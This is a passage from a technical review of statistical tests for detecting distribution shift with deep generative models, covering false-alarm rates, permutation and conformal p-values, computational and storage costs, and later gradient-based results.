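Choi and colleagues mainly proposed a different score, which averages an image's log-likelihood over several models and subtracts the variance between them. They reported that it separated SVHN from CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues couldn't reproduce this with five Glow models. SVHN's house numbers scored at least as high as CIFAR-10's photographs, so they left the method out.

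### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

The typicality test had a low detection rate on CIFAR-100, about 20% with 150 images per batch. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the data sets' documentation shows that it isn't.

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes both collections. Each contains 60,000 images, so one could be a subset of the other only if they were identical. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images in each of ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has 600 in each of a hundred. None of the ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) appears among the hundred. The nearest match is the pickup truck, a CIFAR-100 class that CIFAR-10 excludes from both its automobiles and its trucks.

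CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both labelled selections from 80 million tiny images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures gathered from the web through image searches. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's had near-duplicates among the training images of the same collection.

The images' common source better explains the low detection rate. The images have the same resolution and similar colours, backgrounds and compression, and differ mainly in what they show. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected in 2018 that their models captured such low-level statistics rather than content. If so, a lion and a cat photographed in similar ways would get similar likelihoods.

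Whether the 20% counts as a failure depends on what the operator wants to detect. A classifier trained only on CIFAR-10's ten classes will give a wrong answer for every CIFAR-100 image, so its operator would want an alarm. An operator checking for a faulty camera or a change in image processing might not want one. The null hypothesis is false in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

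### Portraits against everything else

The earlier example of Glow trained on CelebA portraits is a harder case because larger batches don't help. Any typicality threshold low enough to reject CIFAR images would also reject new portraits, as Nalisnick and colleagues illustrated with resampled batches of 200.

They don't report results for the KS test on this pair. The test would have little difference to detect, since they describe the two distributions of log-likelihoods as matching almost perfectly. They say the same of the PixelCNN's likelihoods for clothing and letters, yet MMD detected every batch of ten there. MMD might therefore succeed on the portraits too, but they didn't run it on any of the colour images.

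## How far can the false-alarm rates be trusted, and what does validation data add?

Nalisnick and colleagues set every test to reject 1% of ordinary batches. On FashionMNIST, the t-test and the KS test came close to that rate, but the typicality test and MMD rejected about three times as many. A test with a looser threshold also rejects more shifted batches, which could explain all of the typicality test's lead over the t-test on pairs.

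### The measured rates

The table gives the percentage of unseen in-distribution batches that each test rejected in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments. The three numbers in each cell are for batches of 2, 10 and 25 images. The averages are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | t-test | KS test | Typicality test | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, FashionMNIST | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 1 | 5, 2, 4 |
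| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | 1, 1, 2 | 0, 2, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 5, 6 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | 1, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 2 | 3, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Average, FashionMNIST | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Glow, SVHN | 0, 4, 3 | 0, 8, 3 | 1, 0, 2 | not run |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | 1, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | not run |
| Glow, ImageNet | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | not run |
| Average, natural images | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 | not run |

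A test at level 0.01 should have a false-alarm rate of 1%, rather than the zero that Nalisnick and colleagues describe as ideal, because a lower rate reduces the test's power to detect a shift.

The KS test's average false-alarm rates look better than they should, because its p-value formula probably stopped it from rejecting any pairs. Excluding pairs, the averages are 1.8% on FashionMNIST and 2.7% on natural images.

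With the SVHN model, the KS test rejected 8% of ordinary batches of ten but only 3% of batches of 25. This drop is hard to explain, and the paper doesn't comment on it. If unseen house numbers had different log-likelihoods from the training images, the test should have rejected a larger share of the bigger batches.

### Why 50 resampled batches are too few

The typicality test and MMD take their thresholds from 50 batches of validation images. The 0.99 quantile of 50 numbers is the largest of them or a value just below it.

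Suppose the threshold is the largest of the 50 statistics from in-distribution batches. A new in-distribution batch is effectively a 51st draw from the same distribution, and each of the 51 is equally likely to have the highest statistic, so the new batch exceeds the threshold with probability 1/51, or about 2%. Software that interpolates between the two largest values, as NumPy does by default, gives a slightly lower threshold, which raises the false-alarm rate to about 2.7%.

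This is close to the 3.1% and 3.4% measured on FashionMNIST. It doesn't match the typicality test's 1.0% average on natural images, although the paper describes the same procedure for both.

A rate of 2% is also an average over many possible thresholds, but an operator sets one threshold and keeps it. If that threshold is the largest of 50 statistics, the true false-alarm rate has a 40% chance of being below 1% and about an 8% chance of being above 5%.

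Statisticians have a standard correction for tests that use random resamples. If $b$ of $w$ resampled statistics are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{w+1},$$

a formula that *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves exact under certain conditions. The extra one counts the observed data as one of the possible draws. Many programs leave it out and report $b/w$, which *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) finds is usually too small by about $1/w$. With 50 resamples, that is an error of two percentage points in a test at the 1% level.

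With the correction, the smallest possible p-value from 50 resamples is 1/51, so a test at level 0.01 could never reject. Davidson and MacKinnon, in *Bootstrap Tests*, give the general rule that for $w$ resamples, the level times $w+1$ must be a whole number. At level 0.01, the smallest suitable number of resamples is 99. Racine and MacKinnon (2004), in *Simulation-based Tests that can Use Any Number of Simulations*, point out that an otherwise exact test rejects too often or too rarely when the number of resamples breaks this rule.

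A test with 99 resamples has the right false-alarm rate on average, but it loses power because its threshold is noisy. In one of Davidson and MacKinnon's simulations, a test with an exactly known threshold rejected 62% of the time at level 0.01, while the same test with 99 resamples rejected 50%. They estimate that keeping the power loss below one percentage point takes about 1,499 resamples. For the typicality test, each extra resample only requires averaging a few log-likelihoods that the operator has already computed.

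### Power at equal false-alarm rates

A small change in the false-alarm rate can greatly affect power. For a pair of images whose mean log-likelihood has shifted by one standard deviation, the t-test has 12% power at level 0.01. Raising the level to 0.03 reduces the rejection distance from 1.82 to 1.53 standard deviations and increases the power to 22%.

The typicality test detected 36% of shifted pairs on average in the greyscale experiments, compared with 26% for the t-test. To estimate how much of this gap a looser threshold could explain, we can assume normal log-likelihoods and infer the size of the shift from each of the t-test's detection rates, then calculate what the t-test would have detected at the typicality test's measured false-alarm rate. The result depends on how spread out the shifted log-likelihoods are, so the table gives two versions. The table omits letters under the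 PixelCNN and the VAE, where the two tests performed almost identically.

| Shift, pairs of images | t-test, measured | t-test with looser threshold, same spread | t-test with looser threshold, half the spread | Typicality test, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Glow | 8% | 12% | 18% | 14% |
| Letters, Glow | 6% | 10% | 15% | 8% |
| Digits, PixelCNN | 23% | 37% | 53% | 56% |
| Digits, VAE | 20% | 33% | 49% | 37% |

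Across all six shifts, the t-test with the looser threshold would have averaged between 32% and 39%, a range that includes the typicality test's 36%. The looser threshold could therefore account for the typicality test's entire advantage. The published false-alarm rates are rounded and real log-likelihoods aren't exactly normal, so this isn't proof.

The results on natural images support the same conclusion. On these images, the typicality test had no more false alarms than the t-test on average, and its detection rates for pairs were within three percentage points of the t-test's on all six shifts.

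A direct check would be to plot each test's power against its actual false-alarm rate. Davidson and MacKinnon call this the size-power function, and the area under it is the AUROC. Nalisnick and colleagues report only one threshold per test, so their tables don't give the curve.

MMD also benefited from a loose threshold. Under Glow, it rejected 4% of letter pairs and 5% of ordinary clothing pairs, so its detections were no better than chance. But a loose threshold can't explain why it detected so many more letters than the t-test under the PixelCNN.

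### What validation data corrects

Nalisnick and colleagues hold out validation images to correct for overfitting, which makes the likelihoods of training images slightly higher than those of new ones. The t-test and the KS test in their comparison used the training images as the reference sample, so this gap raises their false-alarm rates as batches grow. If training images have a mean log-likelihood 0.1 standard deviations above that of new images, the t-test at level 0.01 has a false-alarm rate of:

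- 1.1% with two images
- 1.4% with ten
- 2.0% with 25
- 9% with 150

The measured rates are consistent with a gap of about this size. Without the puzzling SVHN model, the t-test's false-alarm rate averaged 1.0% for pairs, 1.4% for batches of ten and 1.6% for batches of 25. This is weak evidence because the rates were published only to the nearest percentage point.

The typicality test's threshold allows for the gap because it comes from validation images. But the threshold is the same distance from the training mean on both sides, and new images average slightly below that mean. With a gap of 0.1 standard deviations and batches of 150, the test rejects a batch if its mean is 0.19 standard deviations below that of ordinary new images or 0.39 above it. The correction therefore makes the test less sensitive to unusually high likelihoods, such as those a CIFAR-10 model assigns to house numbers.

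A simpler correction is to use validation images as the reference sample. The batch and the reference sample then have the same mean log-likelihood unless the data has shifted, so the test is equally sensitive in both directions. Student's formula works just as well with these held-out images. Nalisnick and colleagues list the lack of validation data as a limitation of the t-test, but it came from their setup.

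Held-out images can also provide a test with an exact false-alarm rate, whatever the distribution of the log-likelihoods. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes the method for single data points. A model is trained on one part of the data and used to score each of $n$ held-out points. To get the p-value of a new point, count the held-out points whose scores are at least as unusual, add one, and divide by $n+1$.

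The same method works for batches if the operator divides the held-out images into separate batches of size $M$ and computes the test statistic for each. A test at level 0.01 needs at least 99 batches, which means 198 images for pairs, 990 for batches of ten and 2,475 for batches of 25. Resampling with replacement, as in the typicality test, can work with fewer images because it uses each one several times, but the exact guarantee no longer holds.

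### Permutation tests

A permutation test sets its threshold by shuffling the batch and the reference sample together. The tester:

1. computes the statistic for the real batch and reference sample, for instance the difference in mean log-likelihood or the MMD;
2. pools all $M+N$ images and randomly picks $M$ of them as a pretend batch, leaving the rest as a pretend reference sample;
3. computes the statistic again for this split;
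4. repeats the last two steps $w$ times and calculates the p-value $(b+1)/(w+1)$, where $b$ is the number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one.

The test relies on exchangeability, which means reordering the pooled data doesn't change its joint distribution. If the batch and the reference sample come from the same source, the real split is one of many equally likely splits, so it has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top 1%. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) treats two-sample testing as equivalent to testing for exchangeability.

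The guarantee holds for any sample size, and *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that it still holds when the tester tries only a random selection of the possible shuffles. The guarantee is especially useful for MMD, because the alternative is to use the statistic's large-sample distribution, which *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) describes as that of an infinite weighted sum of chi-square variables. Kernel tests usually use between 100 and 1,000 shuffles, according to *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022).

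A permutation test can work on small batches if the reference sample is large enough. With two new images and 13 reference images, there are 105 ways to choose which two are labelled new, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/105, just below 0.01. A permutation version of the KS test could therefore have rejected pairs in 2019.

The false-alarm guarantee doesn't hold when the reference images are training images. A CIFAR-10 photograph in the training set and a new one from the same source are interchangeable before training, but their log-likelihoods under the trained model are not, because the model's parameters depend on the first photograph and not on the second.

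In an extreme case, a model might memorise its training images and give them all higher likelihoods than any new image. Every new batch would then have a lower mean log-likelihood than any other group of the same size in the pool. With enough reference images and shuffles, a permutation test at a nominal level of 0.01 would reject practically every ordinary batch. The test would be valid only if the tester retrained the model after each shuffle, which is impractical for a deep network.

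Held-out images restore exchangeability because the model was trained on neither them nor the new batch. The same applies to a test on gradients, because fitting the model makes the average parameter score zero on the training images but not necessarily on new ones.

### One reference sample, many batches

A test with a correct false-alarm rate will still raise many false alarms if an operator runs it often. At level 0.01, it will flag about ten in a thousand ordinary batches. The typicality test averaged a false-alarm rate of 3.1% on FashionMNIST, which would mean about 31 in a thousand.

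These alarms aren't independent, because the operator compares every batch with the same held-out data. Bates and colleagues warn that the usual guarantee holds only on average over the held-out samples an operator might have drawn. An operator with an "unlucky" sample will get too many false alarms for as long as they use it. With 99 held-out batches, the true rate has about a 5% chance of being above 3%. With 999, the rate is 1% on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points.

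The size of the held-out sample also matters when a test combines evidence from several images. Bates and colleagues studied Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the images' p-values. Each p-value is valid on its own, but they all depend on the same held-out images, so they tend to be too low or too high together. At level 0.05, with a batch three times as large as the held-out sample, the theoretical false-alarm rate was 20.5%. For a batch of 25 at level 0.01, their formula gives a rate of about 1.9% with 100 held-out images and almost exactly 1% with 5,000. Student's test accounts for a small reference sample through the $1/N$ term in its formula.

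One way to limit false alarms is to use a much stricter significance level. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a thousand batches below about 1%, each test would need a level of 0.00001. At that level, the t-test's power to detect a shift of one standard deviation in batches of ten would fall from 72% to about 10%.

A less drastic approach is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of alarms that are false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 batches of ten have shifted by one standard deviation. At a type-I error rate of 1%, the t-test would detect about 14 of them and raise about ten false alarms, so roughly 40% of its alarms would be false.

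The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure chooses a threshold that adapts to the data. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is now the allowed false discovery rate. It rejects the $k$ hypotheses with the smallest p-values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that sharing held-out data makes the p-values dependent, which many procedures don't allow. Bates and colleagues prove that Benjamini-Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate on average despite this dependence.

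Bergamin and colleagues applied the procedure to single images. They held out 3,000 test images to compute p-values for the typicality test and the score test, and combined the two p-values for each image with Fisher's method. They then tried to pick out the out-of-distribution images from a mix of in-distribution and out-of-distribution test images. With a model trained on FashionMNIST, they wrongly rejected less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the clothing images and missed few digits at low $\alpha$.

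That result is encouraging, but it measures the type-I error instead of the false discovery rate. The CIFAR-10 experiment shows how different the two can be. With $\alpha$ below 0.2, the procedure rejected only five images, all of them ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Because the test included about 7,000 photographs, the type-I error was below 0.1%, but the false discovery proportion was 100%.

Bergamin and colleagues attribute the failure to the weakness of the statistics on CIFAR-10. That explains why the procedure detected no house numbers, but not why it rejected five photographs at every low significance level. It probably rejected them because the p-values were calculated without adding one to the count. An image with a more extreme statistic than all 3,000 validation images then gets a p-value of exactly zero. This makes the combined p-value from Fisher's method zero too, so the procedure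 rejects at any level.

Each of the 7,000 photographs has a one in 3,001 chance of exceeding every validation image on a given statistic. The expected number of such photographs is therefore 2.3 per statistic and 4.7 for the two together, which is consistent with the observed number. With the correction, a photograph that was extreme on one statistic and average on the other would have a combined p-value of about 0.0016. Rejecting five of at least 27,000 images at $\alpha = 0.2$ requires p-values below 0.00004, so the procedure would probably have rejected none of them.

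## What does each test cost, and must the training data be kept?

Running the generative model takes nearly all the computing time in each of these tests, including maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a Fisher kernel, provided the operator processes the reference sample in advance. With the Fisher kernel that Nalisnick and colleagues used, a single stored average can replace all the training images, although they objected that MMD needs training data at test time.

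### Running the model

A test on log-likelihoods has to run every new image through the model. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) used a Glow model with about 44 million parameters in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*. This convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image. If it has the same layout as the original Glow, computing the likelihood of one CIFAR-10 image takes roughly 4 billion multiplications, and a batch of 25 takes roughly 100 billion.

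Diffusion models are much slower. They generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, and approximating the likelihood means running the network once per step. With 1,000 steps, Dauncey and colleagues needed about a minute per image, or 25 minutes for a batch of 25. They therefore used the log-likelihood of a single step, which takes one run of the network.

MMD with a Fisher kernel also needs gradients. Back-propagation computes these by working backwards through the network's layers after the forward pass computes the likelihood. The backward pass takes about as many multiplications as the forward pass for gradients with respect to the input, and about twice as many for gradients with respect to the parameters. For the 25 images, the total would rise from 100 billion multiplications to about 200 billion or 300 billion, respectively.

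### Separate gradients for each image

Software normally returns the parameter gradient summed over a batch, because training uses that sum. The simplest way to get a separate gradient for each image is to run back-propagation on one image at a time. This is far slower than the operation count suggests, because graphics processors are efficient only when they handle many images at once (Goodfellow, 2015, *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*).

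Faster methods exist, but they use more memory. *Adaptive Optimization with Examplewise Gradients* (2021) describes one that computes all the gradients in parallel. The method handles one layer at a time, so the extra memory is the batch size times the number of parameters in one layer. It was still noticeably slower than ordinary training on some tasks. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that operation counts don't reliably predict which method is fastest on a graphics processor, so users have to time each method.

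The usual MMD estimate uses only the batch's average gradient, which is the gradient of the average log-likelihood, so one backward pass on the whole batch is enough and no separate gradients are needed. Dauncey and colleagues' method also takes just one gradient, that of the batch's summed log-likelihood.

The unbiased estimate also needs the squared length of each image's gradient, since it leaves out each image's similarity to itself. Write $s_i$ for the parameter score of image $i$. The average similarity between different images in the batch is then

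$$\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\left(\Big\|\sum_i s_i\Big\|^2 - \sum_i \|s_i\|^2\right).$$

Goodfellow gives a way to find the lengths $\|s_i\|$ in a fully connected network with little extra computation. Let $h$ be the vector that enters a layer and $g$ the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the values that the layer's weights produce from $h$. The gradient for the weights is a matrix containing the product of each entry of $h$ with each entry of $g$, so its squared length is $\|h\|^2\|g\|^2$. Back-propagation already computes both vectors, so the software never has to build the matrix.

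The diagonal approximation to the Fisher information matrix requires a separate gradient for each training image. It averages the square of each gradient entry over the images, and those squares can't be recovered from the summed gradient. Bergamin and colleagues computed it by looping through the images one at a time, which is slow but happens only once, before deployment.

Gradients with respect to the input, which Nalisnick and colleagues used in 2019, avoid the problem. Each image's log-likelihood depends only on its own pixels, so a single backward pass on the summed log-likelihood returns a separate gradient for every image. This would fail with batch normalization, which rescales each image's values using the rest of the batch, but the 2019 Glow model had no normalization layers.

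### Computing the statistic

Nalisnick and colleagues describe how the computation needed for each statistic grows with the batch size $M$, the reference sample size $N$ and the number of input values $d$. The last column gives the results of their formulas for CIFAR-10, with $M = 25$ images, $N = 50{,}000$ training images and $d = 3{,}072$.

| Test | Growth in cost | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
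| t-test and typicality test | $M$ | 25 |
| KS test | $M \log M$ | 116 |
| Kernelized Stein discrepancy | $M^2 d$ | 1.9 million |
| MMD | $NMd$ | 3.8 billion |

The figure for the KS test covers only sorting the batch. If the reference log-likelihoods are already sorted, locating each new value among them takes about 16 comparisons, or 400 for the batch. This is still negligible next to the 100 billion multiplications that produced the log-likelihoods.

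The MMD figure covers the kernel values between the batch and the reference sample. The kernel values within the reference sample would take another 7.7 trillion multiplications, but they don't depend on the batch, so the operator can compute them once.

Even 3.8 billion multiplications is slightly fewer than the estimated number needed to compute one likelihood under the larger Glow. A graphics processor that performs 5 trillion multiplications a second would finish them in under a millisecond. It is therefore surprising that Nalisnick and colleagues found MMD too computationally demanding for an online system.

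One possible explanation is that their formula leaves out the gradients. If the system recomputed the gradients of all 50,000 training images for every batch, it would do 2,000 times as much work on them as on the 25 new images. With the larger Glow, that would take the same processor at least 80 seconds. The 2019 paper doesn't say whether its code did this, but the operator can avoid it by computing the training images' gradients in advance.

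Kernelized Stein discrepancy (KSD) needs far fewer kernel evaluations than MMD because it compares the batch only with itself. But Nalisnick and colleagues call it the most computationally demanding test, since it requires three model gradients. KSD uses derivatives of the kernel, which have a simple formula for a Gaussian kernel. A Fisher kernel is already made of gradients, so differentiating it requires second derivatives of the log-likelihood and further passes through the model.

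### Replacing the training data with an average

Nalisnick and colleagues call it "undesirable" that MMD needs at least a subset of the training data at test time. Training data can be large or confidential, so an operator may not want to copy it to every device that runs the test. However, MMD with a Fisher kernel is the distance between two average scores. The average for the reference sample never changes, so the operator can compute it once and store it. For each new batch, the test then only has to average the batch's scores and measure the distance to the stored average.

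For 25 images and input scores, this takes about 77,000 additions, plus a few thousand operations for the distance. That is 1/50,000 of the pair-by-pair count, and the result is the same apart from rounding. The stored vector has 3,072 numbers, or 12 kilobytes at four bytes each.

Bergamin and colleagues note that a single pass through the data is enough to compute the averages. This answers the 2019 objection, although they don't discuss it.

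Storing only the average saves even more memory for parameter scores. The average has one entry per parameter, so it is as large as the model. With two million parameters, it takes 8 megabytes, while separate vectors for all 50,000 training images would take 400 gigabytes. The operator can compute the average by adding up the gradients batch by batch, without storing more than one gradient at a time.

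Nalisnick and colleagues switched from parameter scores to input scores because of a memory problem. Storing an average would have removed most of that problem, and even separate gradients for the 25 new images would need only 200 megabytes. The 2019 experiments could therefore have used parameter scores.

Dauncey and colleagues estimate that the full Fisher information matrix for the Glow with 44 million parameters would take up about 7,700 terabytes. The computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The diagonal approximation needs only one number per parameter, so it doubles the storage for MMD from 8 to 16 megabytes in the smaller model.

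The score statistic needs the diagonal but not the average gradient, because the average parameter score of the training data should be close to zero. Bergamin and colleagues prefer it to MMD partly because it avoids a pass through the training set to compute that average. This saves little computation in practice, since their diagonal approximation requires a pass through the same gradients.

Dauncey and colleagues reduce the storage further. They compute the squared length of the batch's gradient in each layer of the network and store only the mean and variance of its logarithm over held-out batches. Their Glow model has 1,353 layers, so they store 2,706 numbers, or about 11 kilobytes.

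### Nonlinear kernels

A Gaussian kernel doesn't allow the same shortcut, because its average feature vector has infinitely many entries. Computing MMD exactly requires the kernel value between each new image and each reference image, so the test has to keep the reference images or their scores.

The comparison doesn't need all 50,000 reference images, though. Its variance is proportional to $1/M + 1/N$, so most of the noise comes from the small batch. With 25 new images, reducing the reference sample from 50,000 to 1,000 raises the variance by only about 2.5%. It also reduces the storage for input scores from 614 to 12 megabytes and the computation from 3.8 billion multiplications to 77 million.

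An operator who can't keep any individual images can use random Fourier features, which approximate the Gaussian kernel with a finite list of features. The method rests on the identity

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\cos\big(\omega\cdot(x-x')\big)\right],$$

where each entry of the random vector $\omega$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sigma$. The tester draws $R$ such vectors and replaces the expectation with an average over them. Since $\cos(a-b) = \cos a\cos b + \sin a\sin b$, each vector contributes two features, $\cos(\omega\cdot x)$ and $\sin(\omega\cdot x)$. MMD becomes the distance between two averages of $2R$ numbers, and the operator can again store the one for the reference sample.

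With $R = 1{,}000$, that average takes 8 kilobytes. The test also needs the random vectors, which take 12 megabytes unless the software regenerates them from a stored seed. Computing the features of 25 images takes about 77 million multiplications, the same as comparing them with 1,000 reference images. Compared with keeping a small reference sample, this method therefore lets the operator delete the images but doesn't make the test faster.

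The approximation weakens the guarantee that MMD with a Gaussian kernel will eventually detect any shift. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* proves that, for any fixed $R$, the test's detection rate stays close to its false-alarm rate for some pairs of different distributions, even with unlimited data. The features compare the distributions at only $R$ frequencies, and two different distributions can agree at all of them. The guarantee holds again if $R$ grows with the sample size, however slowly.

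The paper shows that, for some smooth distributions, the approximate test can detect small differences as well as the exact one with less computation. *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a regularized version of MMD. These results matter less for a batch of 25, because noise limits the test's power at that size and the guarantees apply only to much larger samples.

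### Thresholds and later changes

The typicality test and MMD also need a stored threshold, a single number, for each batch size. If batches might contain from 1 to 150 images, the system stores 150 thresholds.

An operator who later needs a different batch size has to resample the validation data again. The typicality test requires keeping only the log-likelihoods of the 5,000 validation images, which take 20 kilobytes. For MMD, the input scores of the same images would take 61 megabytes. Their parameter scores would take 40 gigabytes, so it is more practical to keep the images and recompute the gradients.

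A permutation test needs more storage because every shuffle mixes the batch with individual reference points, so keeping only the average of the reference sample isn't enough. Storing all $N$ log-likelihoods is easy, but storing the parameter scores would take up to 400 gigabytes.

Retraining the model changes every log-likelihood and gradient, so the operator has to recompute all the stored quantities from the reference data. An operator who expects to update the model should keep that data, even though the test can run without it.

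The table lists what each test must keep while running, in addition to the model. The sizes assume 50,000 reference images with 3,072 values each, a model with two million parameters, and four bytes per number.

| Test | What it keeps from the reference data | Size | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | Mean and variance of the log-likelihoods, and $N$ | 12 bytes | From a formula |
| Typicality test | Mean log-likelihood | 4 bytes | One for each $M$ |
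| KS test | Sorted list of log-likelihoods | 200 KB | From a formula |
| MMD, input scores | Average score | 12 KB | One for each $M$ |
| MMD, parameter scores, unweighted | Average score | 8 MB | One for each $M$ |
| MMD, parameter scores, diagonal weighting | Average score and diagonal | 16 MB | One for each $M$ |
| Score statistic, diagonal weighting | Diagonal | 8 MB | One for each $M$ |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel on input scores | Scores of all reference images, or of 1,000 | 614 MB, or 12 MB | One for each $M$ |
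| MMD, 1,000 random Fourier features | Average of 2,000 features, and a random seed | 8 KB | One for each $M$ |
| KSD | Nothing | None | One for each $M$ |

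## Have later experiments on images and physics data changed the ranking?

Later experiments have changed the 2019 ranking on some shifts, but no test wins on all of them. Gradients beat likelihoods at distinguishing images of digits from images of clothing, where MMD mostly did poorly in 2019, but they do worse than likelihoods at distinguishing house numbers from photographs. Each new experiment also changed something besides the test, such as the kind of gradient or the measure of success, so none directly repeats the 2019 comparison.

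### Gradients against likelihoods on pairs of images

Bergamin and colleagues tested pairs of images with five models per training set: two PixelCNN++ models (an improved PixelCNN), two Glow models that differed only in the training algorithm (RMSProp or Adam), and a VAE with several layers of latent variables. For gradients, they used the score statistic with a diagonal information matrix, which gives nearly the same results as MMD with a Fisher kernel. The table gives AUROC, and its last column combines the two statistics, as explained below.

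| Trained on, shifted data | Model | Typicality | Score statistic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | PixelCNN++, with dropout | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| | PixelCNN++, no dropout | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | Glow, RMSProp | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| | Glow, Adam | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| | VAE | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | PixelCNN++, model 1 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| | PixelCNN++, model 2 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
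| | Glow, RMSProp | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| | Glow, Adam | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| | VAE | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Average of five | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The score statistic did better than typicality with all five models on digits and worse with all five on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, neither was much better than guessing, which fits the typicality test's low detection rate there in 2019.

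Bergamin and colleagues trained five VAEs on each dataset to see how much the results depend on one training run, and tested them on single images. On digits, typicality averaged 0.51 and the score statistic 0.95, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01. On house numbers, typicality averaged 0.87 and the score statistic 0.78, with standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.03. The ranking on each shift is therefore unlikely to depend on the training run, at least for VAEs.

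The size of the gap can still vary a lot. The two Glow models for clothing had almost the same likelihood on test images, at 3.04 and 3.02 bits per dimension, but typicality scored 0.62 with one and 0.85 with the other. Even with two saved versions of the same CIFAR-10 model that had equal test likelihoods, the score statistic's AUROC on single house numbers was 0.79 for one and 0.69 for the other. An operator therefore can't use a model's likelihood to predict how well a test will work with that model.

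### Why gradients did better on digits than in 2019

Part of the difference comes from how success is measured. AUROC covers every possible threshold, while Nalisnick and colleagues counted rejections at a strict one. A test can have a high AUROC and still detect little at level 0.01. For example, by the earlier estimate, the log-likelihoods of digits under the 2019 Glow were 1.3 standard deviations above the training mean, with half the usual spread. With those values, the t-test on batches of two has a power of about 7% but an AUROC of 0.90.

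The same kind of calculation for MMD suggests that the change from rejection rates to AUROC doesn't explain all of the difference between the results. In 2019, MMD rejected 17% of digit pairs under Glow and 5% of ordinary pairs. If its statistic were normally distributed, those rates would correspond to an AUROC of 0.69 if the spread were equal for both kinds of pair, or 0.85 if it were half as large for digit pairs. Both values are below the 0.96 and 0.97 that Bergamin and colleagues found with their Glow models.

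The information weighting, which Nalisnick and colleagues dropped, accounts for some of the improvement. Bergamin and colleagues ran MMD on single images with the diagonal weighting and without it:

| Trained on, shifted data | Model | Weighted | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | PixelCNN++, no dropout | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | Glow, RMSProp | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| | Glow, Adam | 0.85 | 0.72 |
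| CIFAR-10, SVHN | PixelCNN++, model 1 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| | Glow, RMSProp | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | PixelCNN++ | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| | VAE | 0.99 | 0.45 |

On digits, the unweighted version worked well with most models. It beat the weighted version with all five CIFAR-10 models when tested on house numbers (SVHN), but it failed with some models trained on SVHN, a case that is easy for the typicality test. Bergamin and colleagues recommend the weighting because it avoids such failures. They suggest the diagonal approximation may be too crude for their larger models, which would explain why the weighting hurts on CIFAR-10.

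The remaining difference is the kind of gradient. The 2019 experiments used gradients with respect to the pixels, which can be small for mostly black images such as digits and may have been incomplete for the PixelCNN. Bergamin and colleagues used gradients with respect to the parameters, which have neither problem. This probably explains much of the difference in results, but it remains untested because they didn't compare both kinds on the same model.

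### Combining the two statistics

Typicality and the score statistic fail on different shifts, so a test that uses both is safer. Bergamin and colleagues combine them with Fisher's method, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1925. It turns each statistic into a p-value and computes

$$X^2 = -2(\ln p_1 + \ln p_2).$$

If the two p-values are independent and the batch is in-distribution, $X^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom. The combined p-value is then

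$$p = q\,(1 - \ln q), \qquad q = p_1 p_2.$$

Suppose typicality gives a p-value of 0.03 and the score statistic gives 0.04. Neither test would reject at level 0.01 alone, but the combined test would, because its p-value is 0.009. Combining can also lose a detection. If one p-value is 0.002 and the other is 0.9, the combined p-value is 0.013, so the combined test doesn't reject even though the first test alone would.

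On pairs, the combined method beat both separate statistics in 10 of the 15 model-and-shift settings. Its average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for typicality and 0.78 for the score statistic. Its largest shortfall against the better of the two was 0.04, with the RMSProp Glow on digits, where typicality was weak.

The formula assumes that the two statistics are independent. For a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, Bergamin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.014 between them on validation images, and the combined values followed the expected chi-square distribution. For another model, where the statistics may not be independent, an operator can set the threshold for $X^2$ from held-out batches instead of the chi-square distribution.

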